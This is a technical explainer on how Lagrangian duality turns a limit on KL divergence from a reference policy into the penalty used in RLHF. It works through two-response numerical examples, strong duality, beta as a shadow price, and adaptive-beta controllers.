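# Lagrangian duality as a way of limiting policy change in reinforcement learning from human feedback

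## What is being limited when a language model is trained on human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then changes the language model so that its responses score well with the second model. Developers usually keep the language model close to an earlier version of itself, in most cases by subtracting from the score a penalty that grows with the distance between the two versions. Lagrangian duality, a technique from the mathematics of optimisation, shows how to derive such a penalty from a limit on that distance, and determines how large the penalty per unit of distance should be for a given limit.

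The limit applies to how much training changes the probabilities a language model assigns to responses. Given a text, called the prompt, the model produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over possible next ones. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The model therefore assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and reinforcement-learning researchers call this assignment a policy. Training adjusts the model's parameters, of which a large model has billions, but the limit is on the change in probabilities, so two models with different parameters and identical probabilities count as zero distance apart.

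### From human comparisons to a trained policy

Researchers at OpenAI developed the recipe for training language models on human feedback. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used it to make GPT-2 continue stories in a chosen style and summarise articles. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. In the 2022 version, paid labellers first write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. This supervised fine-tuned model is normally the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, in the later steps. Labellers then rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking is split into pairs (36 for nine responses).

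These judgments are noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so it would be a mistake to treat each choice as settling which response is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, handles this by giving every response a score $r$ and letting the difference in scores set the odds of a preference:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

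When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. When one scores 2 higher, its chance is about 88%. The reward model, which outputs $r$, is a neural network, usually a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced. It is trained to raise the probability that the formula gives to the labellers' actual choices. The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, and a reward of zero has no meaning until someone picks a baseline. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

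In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability towards answers that scored well. All this early work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the algorithm. No person needs to look at the answers during this stage. The labellers' judgments affect it only through the reward model, even where the reward model gets them wrong.

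### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The standard measure of movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, with the average taken over responses from the trained policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Take a prompt with just two possible responses. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives them 0.731 and 0.269, or 73/27 in round figures. The divergence is

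$$0.731 \ln\frac{0.731}{0.5} + 0.269 \ln\frac{0.269}{0.5} \approx 0.278 - 0.167 = 0.111$$

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree exactly and positive otherwise.

For real text, the sum over all responses has too many terms to compute, so implementations sample responses from the policy being trained and average their log-ratios, each of which is a sum over tokens. These sums can be large even for short text. In one set of experiments, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats on continuations of only 24 tokens. A typical sample was then about $e^8$, or 3,000, times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference.

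KL divergence is not a true distance, because swapping the two policies changes its value. In the 73/27 example the change is slight, from 0.111 to 0.120 nats, but the difference can be infinite. If the trained policy never produces one of the two responses, the divergence averaged under the trained policy, as in RLHF, is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. Averaged under the reference policy, it is infinite, because the reference produces that response half the time and the trained policy gives it zero probability. If training instead raises a response's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, the divergence is 2.76 nats in the RLHF direction and only 0.69 in the opposite direction. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the RLHF direction heavily penalizes a policy that puts substantial probability where the reference puts little.

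The usual penalty therefore rises much more when a policy adds new material than when it loses old material. It still discourages a policy from collapsing onto one answer, because any single wording of a long text has a minute probability under the reference, and a policy that always produced that wording would have a very large divergence.

### Why stay near the reference at all?

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) uses the KL term both to discourage the policy from collapsing and to keep its outputs from straying too far from those used to train the reward model. A reward model trained on comparisons of ordinary summaries may be wrong about strange ones, and optimisation tends to find strange summaries that score well. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the reward model's score keeps rising while true human approval falls.

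*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) formalises the mismatch between the data a reward model learns from and the data it later scores. The reward model learns from the reference policy's responses to prompts in the labelling pool. Its scores are then used to train a policy that produces different responses, perhaps to different prompts. A limit on KL divergence reduces the difference in responses but not in prompts.

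Ziegler and colleagues also tried another remedy, collecting new comparisons throughout training so that the reward model's data kept up with the policy's responses. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained with a reward model fitted only to the original model's outputs. For the style tasks, collecting new comparisons made no difference. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL limit as a last-resort hedge that caps the damage a faulty reward can do but doesn't correct the fault. That seems right, though capping the damage is very useful when nobody knows where the faults are.

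Another reason to limit policy change is to keep the text fluent. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge style and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic, which made the reference policy part of the task definition. Lambert notes that over-optimised text can contain repetition, sudden switches of language and runs of special characters.

Training on human feedback can also weaken skills that the reward doesn't measure. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including two of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and one of French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues found that increasing the KL penalty reduced the reward significantly and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference gave similar results. Mixing in some ordinary next-word training on pretraining text worked better.

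Later work somewhat strengthens the evidence linking divergence to forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models on new tasks, some by imitation and some by reinforcement learning, and measured how much performance they lost on old ones. Across both methods, forgetting increased with divergence from the original model. A quadratic curve accounted for 96% of the variation in a toy experiment on images of digits and clothing, and for 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), using its own models and tasks, reports a correlation of only 0.52, which means a straight-line fit accounts for about 27% of the variation. In some of its comparisons, a larger divergence did not go with more forgetting. Both papers also average the divergence under the original model, which penalises lost behaviour heavily, whereas RLHF averages it under the model being trained.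 Neither result directly tests the penalty that RLHF uses, so the case for the reference policy rests more securely on the limits of the reward model than on the preservation of skills.

### Distance from the start and distance from the last step

Training proceeds by many small updates, and PPO also restrains how far each one moves the policy from the version immediately before it. This kind of limit is called a trust region. The term is used loosely, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also applies it to the penalty towards the reference, which restrains how far the policy moves from the reference rather than from its previous version.

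The two-response example shows how much divergence from the previous policy can differ from divergence from the starting policy. Suppose the policy starts at 50/50 and each update raises the log-odds of the favoured response by 0.1, so that the first update moves it to about 52.5/47.5. The divergence between each policy and the one before it is roughly 0.001 nats, which almost any trust region would allow. After ten updates, the policy is at 73/27. The ten small divergences add up to about 0.012 nats, but the divergence from the starting policy is 0.111 nats, nearly ten times as much. A rule that limits only the latest update therefore doesn't limit the total change, which can become large when small updates keep moving the policy in the same direction.

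A fixed reference limits how far the policy can drift from the original model, but it eventually impedes training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long training runs for reasoning, the KL term came to dominate the training objective and progress slowed. The remedy was to occasionally replace the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy. Each replacement resets the measured KL divergence to zero, so the total drift from the original model no longer has a fixed bound. Other developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty entirely, arguing that such models need to move far from their starting point. Lambert finds that most RLHF implementations still use the penalty as of 2026.

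### Limits, penalties and prices

Training can keep a policy close to the reference with either a constraint or a penalty. A constraint sets a divergence budget, $\varepsilon$, and training seeks the highest reward among policies whose average divergence from the reference is at most $\varepsilon$ nats. With a penalty, there is no fixed budget, and training maximizes the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. The constraint's Lagrange multiplier is the value of $\beta$ at which the penalty leads to the same policy as the constraint.

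Suppose a bakery may use a shared oven for ten hours a day. It bakes its best-selling loaves first, so each extra hour earns a little less than the one before, and an eleventh hour would bring in £30. The multiplier of the ten-hour limit is therefore £30 an hour. If the oven's owner replaces the limit with a charge of £30 an hour, the bakery still bakes for ten hours, because each of those hours earns more than £30 and an eleventh would not. It would bake for longer if the charge were £20 and stop sooner if it were £50. If the bakery has only enough trade for seven hours of baking, an eleventh hour is worth nothing and the multiplier is zero.

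In RLHF, the limited quantity is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, measured in nats, and the quantity being maximized is the reward model's score. This makes $\beta$ a shadow price in units of reward per nat. *From Approximation to Emergence* also says that $\beta$ "prices movement away from the reference distribution".

Most developers choose the penalty coefficient $\beta$ and then measure the resulting divergence, which can differ from what they expected. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. A given $\beta$ also doesn't carry over between projects, because its effect depends on the scale of the reward, which Ziegler and colleagues rescaled to have a variance of 1 and others did not. A budget in nats avoids that problem because it limits the divergence directly. But both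 the budget and the penalty use an average over prompts. An average of 1 nat over a hundred prompts could mean that the policy hasn't changed on ninety-nine of them and has moved by 100 nats on the other.

### Whose preferences, and when?

The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy is from a reference model. Human preferences enter the training objective only through the reward, which records what certain people chose at a certain time. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes human preferences as "neither homogeneous nor static". Users may want different things from the people whose choices were recorded, and preferences may change after the choices are collected. Either problem can make a policy wrong for its users without changing its KL divergence from the reference.

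The same people sometimes change their minds, either because their moral views slowly shift or because they see how things turned out. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that preference data often come from a single session, which cannot show whether a person would make the same choice later. Someone may like a piece of advice at first but think worse of it after following it, and *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that feedback collected during the conversation misses this later judgment. In these cases the old labels were accurate when they were collected, and asking the same people again would update them.

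In other cases the model serves people whom the labellers never represented. About 40 contractors supplied the InstructGPT labels, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. When Ouyang and colleagues tested their reward models on labellers left out of the training data, accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. This is reassuring about those contractors but is little evidence about other people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and gave different annotators the same prompts to record where they disagreed. Waiting or asking again does not resolve such disagreement. A single reward fitted to everyone's choices can be wrong for a minority even when the labels are new. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, it may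 be better to give that group's labellers more weight than to follow the average.

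## How does Lagrangian relaxation turn a limit on divergence into a penalty?

Take the reward $r$ as fixed, whoever's preferences it records. With a divergence budget of $\varepsilon$ nats, the constrained problem is

$$\max_\pi\; R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad K(\pi)\le\varepsilon$$

Here $R(\pi)$ is the reward averaged over prompts and over the policy's responses to them, and $K(\pi)$ is the KL divergence from the reference policy, averaged over prompts. Optimisation theorists call this maximisation the primal problem. The maximum is over every possible assignment of probabilities to responses, including those that a neural network of a given size could not produce.

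Lagrangian relaxation removes the limit and charges for exceeding it. With a charge of $\beta\ge 0$ per nat, the new objective is the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\beta)=R(\pi)-\beta\,\big(K(\pi)-\varepsilon\big)$$

With a divergence limit $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 nats and a $\beta$ of 2, a policy that diverges by 0.7 nats has 0.4 subtracted from its reward, and one that diverges by 0.3 nats has 0.4 added. The term $\beta\varepsilon$ is the same for every policy, so for any fixed $\beta$, the policy that maximises $L$ also maximises $R-\beta K$, the usual RLHF objective. Finding the $\beta$ at which the penalised optimum also solves the primal problem is harder than writing down the penalty, and requires knowing what that optimum looks like.

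### The best policy for a given β

With $\beta$ fixed, each prompt is a separate problem. For a prompt $x$, the penalised objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Since $r=\beta\ln e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can go inside the logarithm:

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

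This is almost a KL divergence, except that the quantities in the denominator need not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum $Z_\beta(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ gives a proper probability distribution, the Gibbs policy:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\beta(x)}$$

The objective then becomes

$$\beta\ln Z_\beta(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta\big)$$

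Only the second term depends on $\pi$. The divergence in that term has its minimum, zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the best policy. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) uses the same rewriting but leaves out $Z_\beta(x)$, so its weights are not probabilities.

The other common method uses calculus. In *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) add a second multiplier for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, then set the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero. They work on simulated robots and games, use the estimated long-run value of an action in place of the reward, and note that their method is close to relative entropy policy search, from 2010. Some signs are wrong in the intermediate lines of their appendix, though the final formulas are right. *SPO*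 (2024), a later paper on the same family of algorithms, gives the normalising step correctly.

It is easiest to see what the Gibbs policy does by comparing two responses:

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\beta(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

The policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by a factor that depends only on the difference in their rewards. Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep their old odds, and adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing. A response that the reference never produces keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses, though only among those the reference supports, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out. Direct preference optimisation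 (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, starts from the same formula.

Suppose the two responses to the earlier prompt, each with a reference probability of 0.5, have rewards of 1 and 0. At $\beta=1$ the weights are $0.5e\approx1.359$ and 0.5. They add up to 1.859, so the better response gets a probability of $1.359/1.859\approx0.731$. This is the 73/27 policy, which has a divergence of 0.111 nats. At $\beta=0.5$ the better response gets 0.881 and the divergence rises to 0.328 nats.

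### Finding the β that fits the budget

Substituting the Gibbs policy back into the Lagrangian gives the highest value that $L$ can reach at each $\beta$. This is the dual function:

$$g(\beta)=\beta\varepsilon+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\ln Z_\beta(x)=\beta\varepsilon+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over prompts and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}$ averages over the reference policy's responses. Policies no longer appear in it. A search over an astronomically large set of probability distributions has become a search over one number.

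Every value of $g$ is an upper bound on what the primal problem can achieve. If a policy is within budget, then $K(\pi)-\varepsilon$ is zero or negative, so $L(\pi,\beta)$ is at least $R(\pi)$. Since $g(\beta)$ is the maximum of $L(\pi,\beta)$ over all policies, it is also at least $R(\pi)$. This is called weak duality, and Boyd and Vandenberghe stress in *Convex Optimization* that it holds for non-convex problems too. (They minimise instead of maximising, so their bounds are lower bounds.) The dual problem is to find the tightest bound by minimising $g$.

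That is easy in principle, because $g$ is convex. For any one policy, $L(\pi,\beta)$ plotted against $\beta$ is a straight line with slope $\varepsilon-K(\pi)$. The dual function follows whichever line is highest at each $\beta$, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines can only curve upwards. The highest line at a given $\beta$ belongs to the Gibbs policy, which gives the slope of $g$:

$$g'(\beta)=\varepsilon-K(\pi_\beta)$$

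Direct differentiation agrees. It gives $g'(\beta)=\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ln Z_\beta(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r]/\beta\big]$, and since $\ln(\pi_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}})=r/\beta-\ln Z_\beta$, the average in brackets is minus the Gibbs policy's divergence.

A negative slope means that the Gibbs policy exceeds the budget and $\beta$ should rise. A positive slope means that the policy has nats to spare and $\beta$ should fall. The curve reaches its lowest point where the divergence equals the budget. In the two-response example with a budget of 0.111 nats:

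| $\beta$ | Probability of the better response | KL divergence (nats) | $g(\beta)$ | Slope of $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.772 | −0.217 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.731 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.030 | 0.784 | +0.081 |

The rewards are 1 and 0, so the expected reward equals the probability of the better response. At $\beta=1$ the dual function is $0.111+\ln 1.859\approx0.731$, and the Gibbs policy's expected reward is also 0.731. The policy therefore meets the upper bound, so no other policy within the budget of 0.111 nats can do better. The bounds in the other two rows are valid, but no policy within the budget reaches them.

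### Why the two values agree

The problem has strong duality when the lowest upper bound equals the best achievable reward. Otherwise, the difference between them is the duality gap. There is no gap here. If a policy answers each prompt with one of two other policies, chosen with equal probability, its expected reward is exactly halfway between theirs and its divergence is at most halfway. A plot of the best achievable reward against the budget therefore never curves upwards, so at any point a straight line, whose slope is the multiplier, can touch the curve from above without crossing it.

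The argument can still fail if the only such line is vertical, because then no finite $\beta$ matches its slope. Slater's condition rules this out by requiring that some policy have a divergence strictly below the limit. *ARES* (2025), a paper on training models to reason for longer on harder problems, proves strong duality for the average KL budget by observing that the reference policy meets this condition, since its divergence from itself is zero, which is below any positive budget.

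A budget of exactly zero shows why the condition is needed. The only policy allowed is then the reference policy, which earns 0.5 in the example. The dual function approaches 0.5 as $\beta$ grows but never reaches it. Although there is no duality gap, no finite penalty keeps the policy exactly at the reference.

Other constraints don't automatically come with a policy that satisfies them. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) use the same method with a fixed KL weight, but their multiplier enforces a minimum level of welfare for a protected group. They must either assume that some policy exceeds this minimum or certify it from the preference data. They also caution that computing a Gibbs policy exactly is feasible for a finite list of candidate responses but is a substantial assumption for unrestricted text. All of this applies to probability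 distributions, but averaging the parameters of two neural networks doesn't average their probabilities, so a duality gap can reappear in actual training.

Strong duality implies complementary slackness, which means that $\beta\,(K(\pi)-\varepsilon)=0$ at the optimum. Either the divergence $K(\pi)$ equals the limit $\varepsilon$ or the multiplier $\beta$ is zero. In the two-response example, always giving the better response produces a divergence of $\ln 2\approx0.693$ nats and the maximum reward of 1. If the limit is 0.8 nats, the remaining 0.107 nats cannot increase the reward, so the limit does not bind and the multiplier is zero. The Gibbs formula divides by $\beta$, so it gives this policy only in the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

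Budgets are slack mostly in toy examples. To produce only top-scoring responses, a policy must diverge from the reference by at least minus the logarithm of the total probability that the reference gives those responses. Suppose a single 200-token response scores highest, and the reference assigns its tokens an average log-probability of −1. Always giving that response requires a divergence of 200 nats. A budget of a few nats will therefore nearly always bind for a language model with a finely graded reward.

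### β as a price

The multiplier, which sets the penalty per nat of divergence, equals the slope of the best achievable reward as a function of the budget. In the example, the multiplier is 1, and raising the budget from 0.111 to 0.121 nats accordingly raises the expected reward by just under 0.01.

For larger increases in the divergence limit, the multiplier gives only an upper bound on the gain in expected reward. Raising the limit from 0.111 to 0.328 nats adds 0.217 nats, so with a multiplier of 1 the gain can be at most 0.217. The actual gain is 0.150, from 0.731 to 0.881, because reward rises more slowly as the limit increases, and the multiplier falls from 1 to 0.5.

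The multiplier $\beta$ can be translated into human choices if nobody has rescaled the reward model since fitting it. Suppose training ends at $\beta=0.05$. Allowing one more nat of divergence would then raise the average reward by at most 0.05. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose a response that scores 0.05 higher about 51.2% of the time, so the reward model predicts little benefit from the extra nat. If the reward model is wrong about the responses that training has reached, the true benefit may be even smaller, or negative.

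One can also reverse the problem and minimize divergence subject to a required expected reward. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) shows that the solution has the same Gibbs form, with a multiplier of $1/\beta$, measured in nats per unit of reward. In the example, requiring an expected reward of 0.881 gives the same policy as $\beta=0.5$, and at that point the minimum divergence rises at a rate of 2 nats per unit of required reward.

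The paper seems too hasty in using the equivalence to explain why RLHF so often makes a model's outputs less varied. It argues that a policy can satisfy the objective by concentrating on a few high-reward responses, but the Gibbs policy leaves the odds between equally scored responses unchanged, so the optimum narrows only where scores differ by a lot compared with $\beta$. If a trained model drops one of two equally scored answers, the cause is the training process rather than the optimum of the objective.

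### A fixed β is not a fixed distance

If both rewards double, to 2 and 0, the policy under a budget of 0.111 nats stays at 73/27, because doubling every reward doesn't change which policy has the highest expected reward within the budget. A small increase in the budget now adds twice as much expected reward as before, so the multiplier doubles from 1 to 2. If $\beta$ is instead fixed at 1, the policy moves to 88/12 and the divergence almost triples, from 0.111 to 0.328 nats. The Gibbs policy depends on $r$ and $\beta$ only through the ratio $r/\beta$, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

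Researchers often blur this difference. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), for instance, presents the objective with a fixed $\beta$ as a constrained optimisation problem, though it contains no limit. The description is defensible in a weak sense, because every positive $\beta$ corresponds to some budget, namely the divergence of its Gibbs policy. But nobody chose that budget, and it changes whenever the reward or the mix of prompts changes.

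Designers of reinforcement-learning algorithms for other tasks have mostly preferred to set the limit rather than the penalty weight. Abdolmaleki and colleagues chose the limit because the relative scale of reward and divergence is arbitrary. They used one divergence limit for all their simulated robot tasks, then kept it for five Atari games, where the results were competitive with established methods on some and well behind on others. *V-MPO* (2019) calls a limit more convenient than tuning the weight directly, and *SPO* reports that a single limit worked in every environment tried. These algorithms apply the limit to single updates, so their results are evidence that a limit works well across different reward scales, but little evidence about how far a language model should end up from its reference.

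There is also a reasonable case for the fixed penalty, which responds less to small differences in reward. Suppose the rewards are 0.01 and 0, a difference that may well be noise in the reward model. A budget of 0.111 nats still moves the policy to 73/27, because the constraint allows any divergence within the budget, however small the gain. The multiplier falls to 0.01. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the better response goes only from 50% to 50.25%, which seems more sensible. *ARES* adjusts its multiplier during training but keeps it above a set minimum, and a minimum like that would prevent the largest policy shifts in response to small reward differences.

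Whether a policy should move further when rewards double depends on why they doubled. A gap of 1 in a Bradley-Terry reward corresponds to people choosing the better response 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 to 88%. If the rewards doubled because labellers were that much more consistent, their choices are stronger evidence. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, argues that aligning a language model can be seen as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence. On that view, the policy should move further when the evidence is stronger, as it does with a fixed $\beta$. If the rewards doubled only because an engineer changed their normalisation, the evidence is the same and doesn't justify the extra movement.

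A budget lets one bound in advance the average of anything one can measure, not just reward. The proof of weak duality works for any function put in place of $r$, such as the length of a response or whether it contains an insult. Minimising the corresponding dual function gives the highest average that any policy within the budget can have. *ARES* uses this result, which it calls the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, to bound how much longer a model's reasoning can become.

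This guarantee weakens as the budget grows. A simpler bound, Pinsker's inequality, implies that the probability of any type of response can change by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. For 0.111 nats that is 0.236, and the actual change in the example is 0.231. Above 2 nats the bound exceeds 1 and rules out nothing. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a budget of 8 nats in one set of experiments. By the exact calculation, that budget allows a type of response that the reference produces once in a million times to rise to about 63%, and whether it does depends only on the reward.

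### One budget for many prompts

A single limit on the average divergence produces a single $\beta$, so the penalty per nat of divergence is the same for every prompt. The policy changes most on the prompts where a nat of divergence adds the most reward.

Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has two responses that the reference gives equal probability. The rewards are 2 and 0 on prompt A, and 0.5 and 0 on prompt B. At $\beta=1$ the policy diverges from the reference by 0.328 nats on A and 0.030 on B, an average of 0.179. Prompt A accounts for 92% of the total. If each prompt instead has its own limit of 0.179 nats, the better response gets a probability of 0.790 on both, and the average reward falls from 1.036 to 0.987. Replacing an average limit with separate limits of the same size can never raise the best achievable average reward, because any policy that meets every separate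 limit also meets the average one.

Separate limits need separate multipliers. The dual function splits into one for each prompt,

$$g_x(\beta_x)=\beta_x\varepsilon+\beta_x\ln Z_{\beta_x}(x)$$

and each has its own minimum. In the example the prices come out at 1.51 on prompt A and 0.38 on prompt B. Jeong, Springenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation from Suboptimal Experts*, do this for simulated robots. They limit the divergence in every state the robot might be in, and for each state in a training batch they take several gradient steps on its own dual function. They note that other researchers often relax the requirement to an average over states.

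Which limit is better depends on how far one trusts large differences in reward. If the differences are real, the average limit rightly concentrates change on the prompts where it helps most and leaves the policy nearly unchanged where the responses are about equally good. If the reward model badly overrates some response to prompt A, the average limit lets the policy use most of the allowed divergence on that mistake, whereas a separate limit for each prompt caps the change on A. With separate limits, however, the policy also uses all the divergence it is allowed on prompts like B, where the reward barely distinguishes the responses. As a compromise, *ARES* groups prompts by difficulty and gives each group its own limit and multiplier.

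## How are the limits enforced during training?

The dual function has slope $\varepsilon-K(\pi_\beta)$, so $\beta$ should increase when the policy's divergence exceeds $\varepsilon$ and decrease when it is below $\varepsilon$. Strictly, this holds only for the Gibbs policy, the best policy at the current $\beta$, which a training run never has. Training instead uses a partly optimized neural network and estimates its divergence using a batch of sampled responses, so practical methods only approximate the dual problem. Most training runs also limit how far each update can move the policy, which is a separate constraint with its own multiplier.

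### Keeping β fixed

The simplest method is to choose one $\beta$ and keep it for the whole run. In 2022 the developers of InstructGPT tried a range of values and had people rate the resulting models' answers. Values of 0 and 2 both led to poor ratings, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, since a good $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward and much else. The poor result at 0 is more informative because those runs still used PPO, which restrains each update, and this evidently did not replace the reference penalty.

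The best values of $\beta$ look very low when put into the Gibbs formula. At $\beta=0.02$, the Gibbs policy multiplies a response's odds by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, for each extra unit of reward. The trained models were almost certainly far from that policy, so their final divergence must have depended on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on $\beta$.

A fixed $\beta$ determines where training would eventually converge, but developers usually stop it earlier. This would explain why Ziegler and colleagues' runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For a given reward, the penalised objective has only one optimum, so runs that reached it would have had the same divergence.

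### Moving β with the divergence

The textbook alternative is gradient descent on the dual function. After each round of training, one measures the divergence $K$ and changes the multiplier in proportion to the excess:

$$\beta \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\beta+\eta\,(K-\varepsilon)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how strongly $\beta$ responds. The maximum keeps $\beta$ from going negative, because a negative penalty would reward the policy for diverging. Optimisation theorists call this update a projected dual step.

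In the earlier two-response example, the rewards are 1 and 0 and the budget is 0.111 nats, for which the right $\beta$ is 1. Suppose $\beta$ starts at 0.5, where the divergence is 0.328 nats. With $\eta=1$, the first step adds the excess of 0.217, raising $\beta$ to 0.717. The divergence falls to 0.195 nats, and the next two steps raise $\beta$ to 0.801 and 0.852. The steps shrink as the divergence approaches the budget. This assumes that the policy reaches its new optimum before $\beta$ changes again, but real training usually allows only a few policy updates between changes to $\beta$.

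The step size $\eta$ is hard to choose. With a budget of 8 nats, a policy that is 25% over budget exceeds it by 2 nats. A step size of 1 would then add 2 to $\beta$ in one update, when the right value might be 0.02. Doubling all the rewards also doubles the right $\beta$, so reaching it with the same $\eta$ takes longer.

Ziegler and colleagues avoided both problems by using relative changes. To make runs with different random seeds comparable, they adjusted $\beta$ in some experiments as follows:

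$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{K_t-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

The first formula gives the error as a fraction of the target and limits it to 20% in either direction. The second raises or lowers $\beta$ by a tenth of that fraction. With a target of 8 nats, a measured divergence of 8.4 raises $\beta$ by 0.5%. Divergences of 10 and 50 both raise it by 2%.

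This update is close to a dual step on the logarithm of $\beta$. It moves $\beta$ in the same direction as the ordinary dual step and stops at the same point, where the divergence equals the target. Because each change is proportional to the current $\beta$, the same settings work whether the right $\beta$ is 0.02 or 2. The drawback is that $\beta$ can never reach zero, though it can shrink towards zero when the divergence stays below the target.

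The rule also changes $\beta$ slowly. At 2% per update, a tenfold increase takes 116 updates. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million responses, in batches of 1,024 for the style tasks, or about 1,950 batches. If $\beta$ changes once per batch, correcting a starting value that is ten times too low takes about 6% of the run.

The original PPO paper, from 2017, uses a coarser rule. It doubles the penalty weight when the divergence from the previous policy exceeds 1.5 times its target, and halves the weight when the divergence falls below the target divided by 1.5. This controls the size of each update. Ziegler and colleagues used the same kind of feedback to control divergence from the original model.

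### When β lags behind the policy

Adjusting $\beta$ through feedback can fail. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained a 125-million-parameter language model using PPO and the controller from Ziegler and colleagues, starting $\beta$ at 0.05. The reward rose at first, then began to drop midway through training. They attribute the drop to the policy's large deviation from the original model, which made the penalty so large that it dominated the reward. Without any KL penalty, PPO reached a higher reward than their proposed method, but at a much larger divergence.

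That explanation doesn't cover how the policy got so far from the reference while a controller was supposed to be limiting it. A delay in adjusting $\beta$ could be the cause. Suppose $\beta$ starts ten times too low, so the divergence soon passes the target. Because $\beta$ then rises by at most 2% per update, the penalty stays too weak for about the next hundred updates, and the policy keeps moving away. Eventually the penalty is strong enough to pull the policy back, but $\beta$ keeps rising until the divergence returns to the target, so it peaks at that point. The policy then moves closer to the reference than the target requires and loses reward that the budget would have allowed. The same lag can produce repeated oscillation.

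When a policy is over budget, some of its reward comes from changes that the budget doesn't permit. Bringing the policy back within budget therefore lowers the reward, even if the controller is working correctly.

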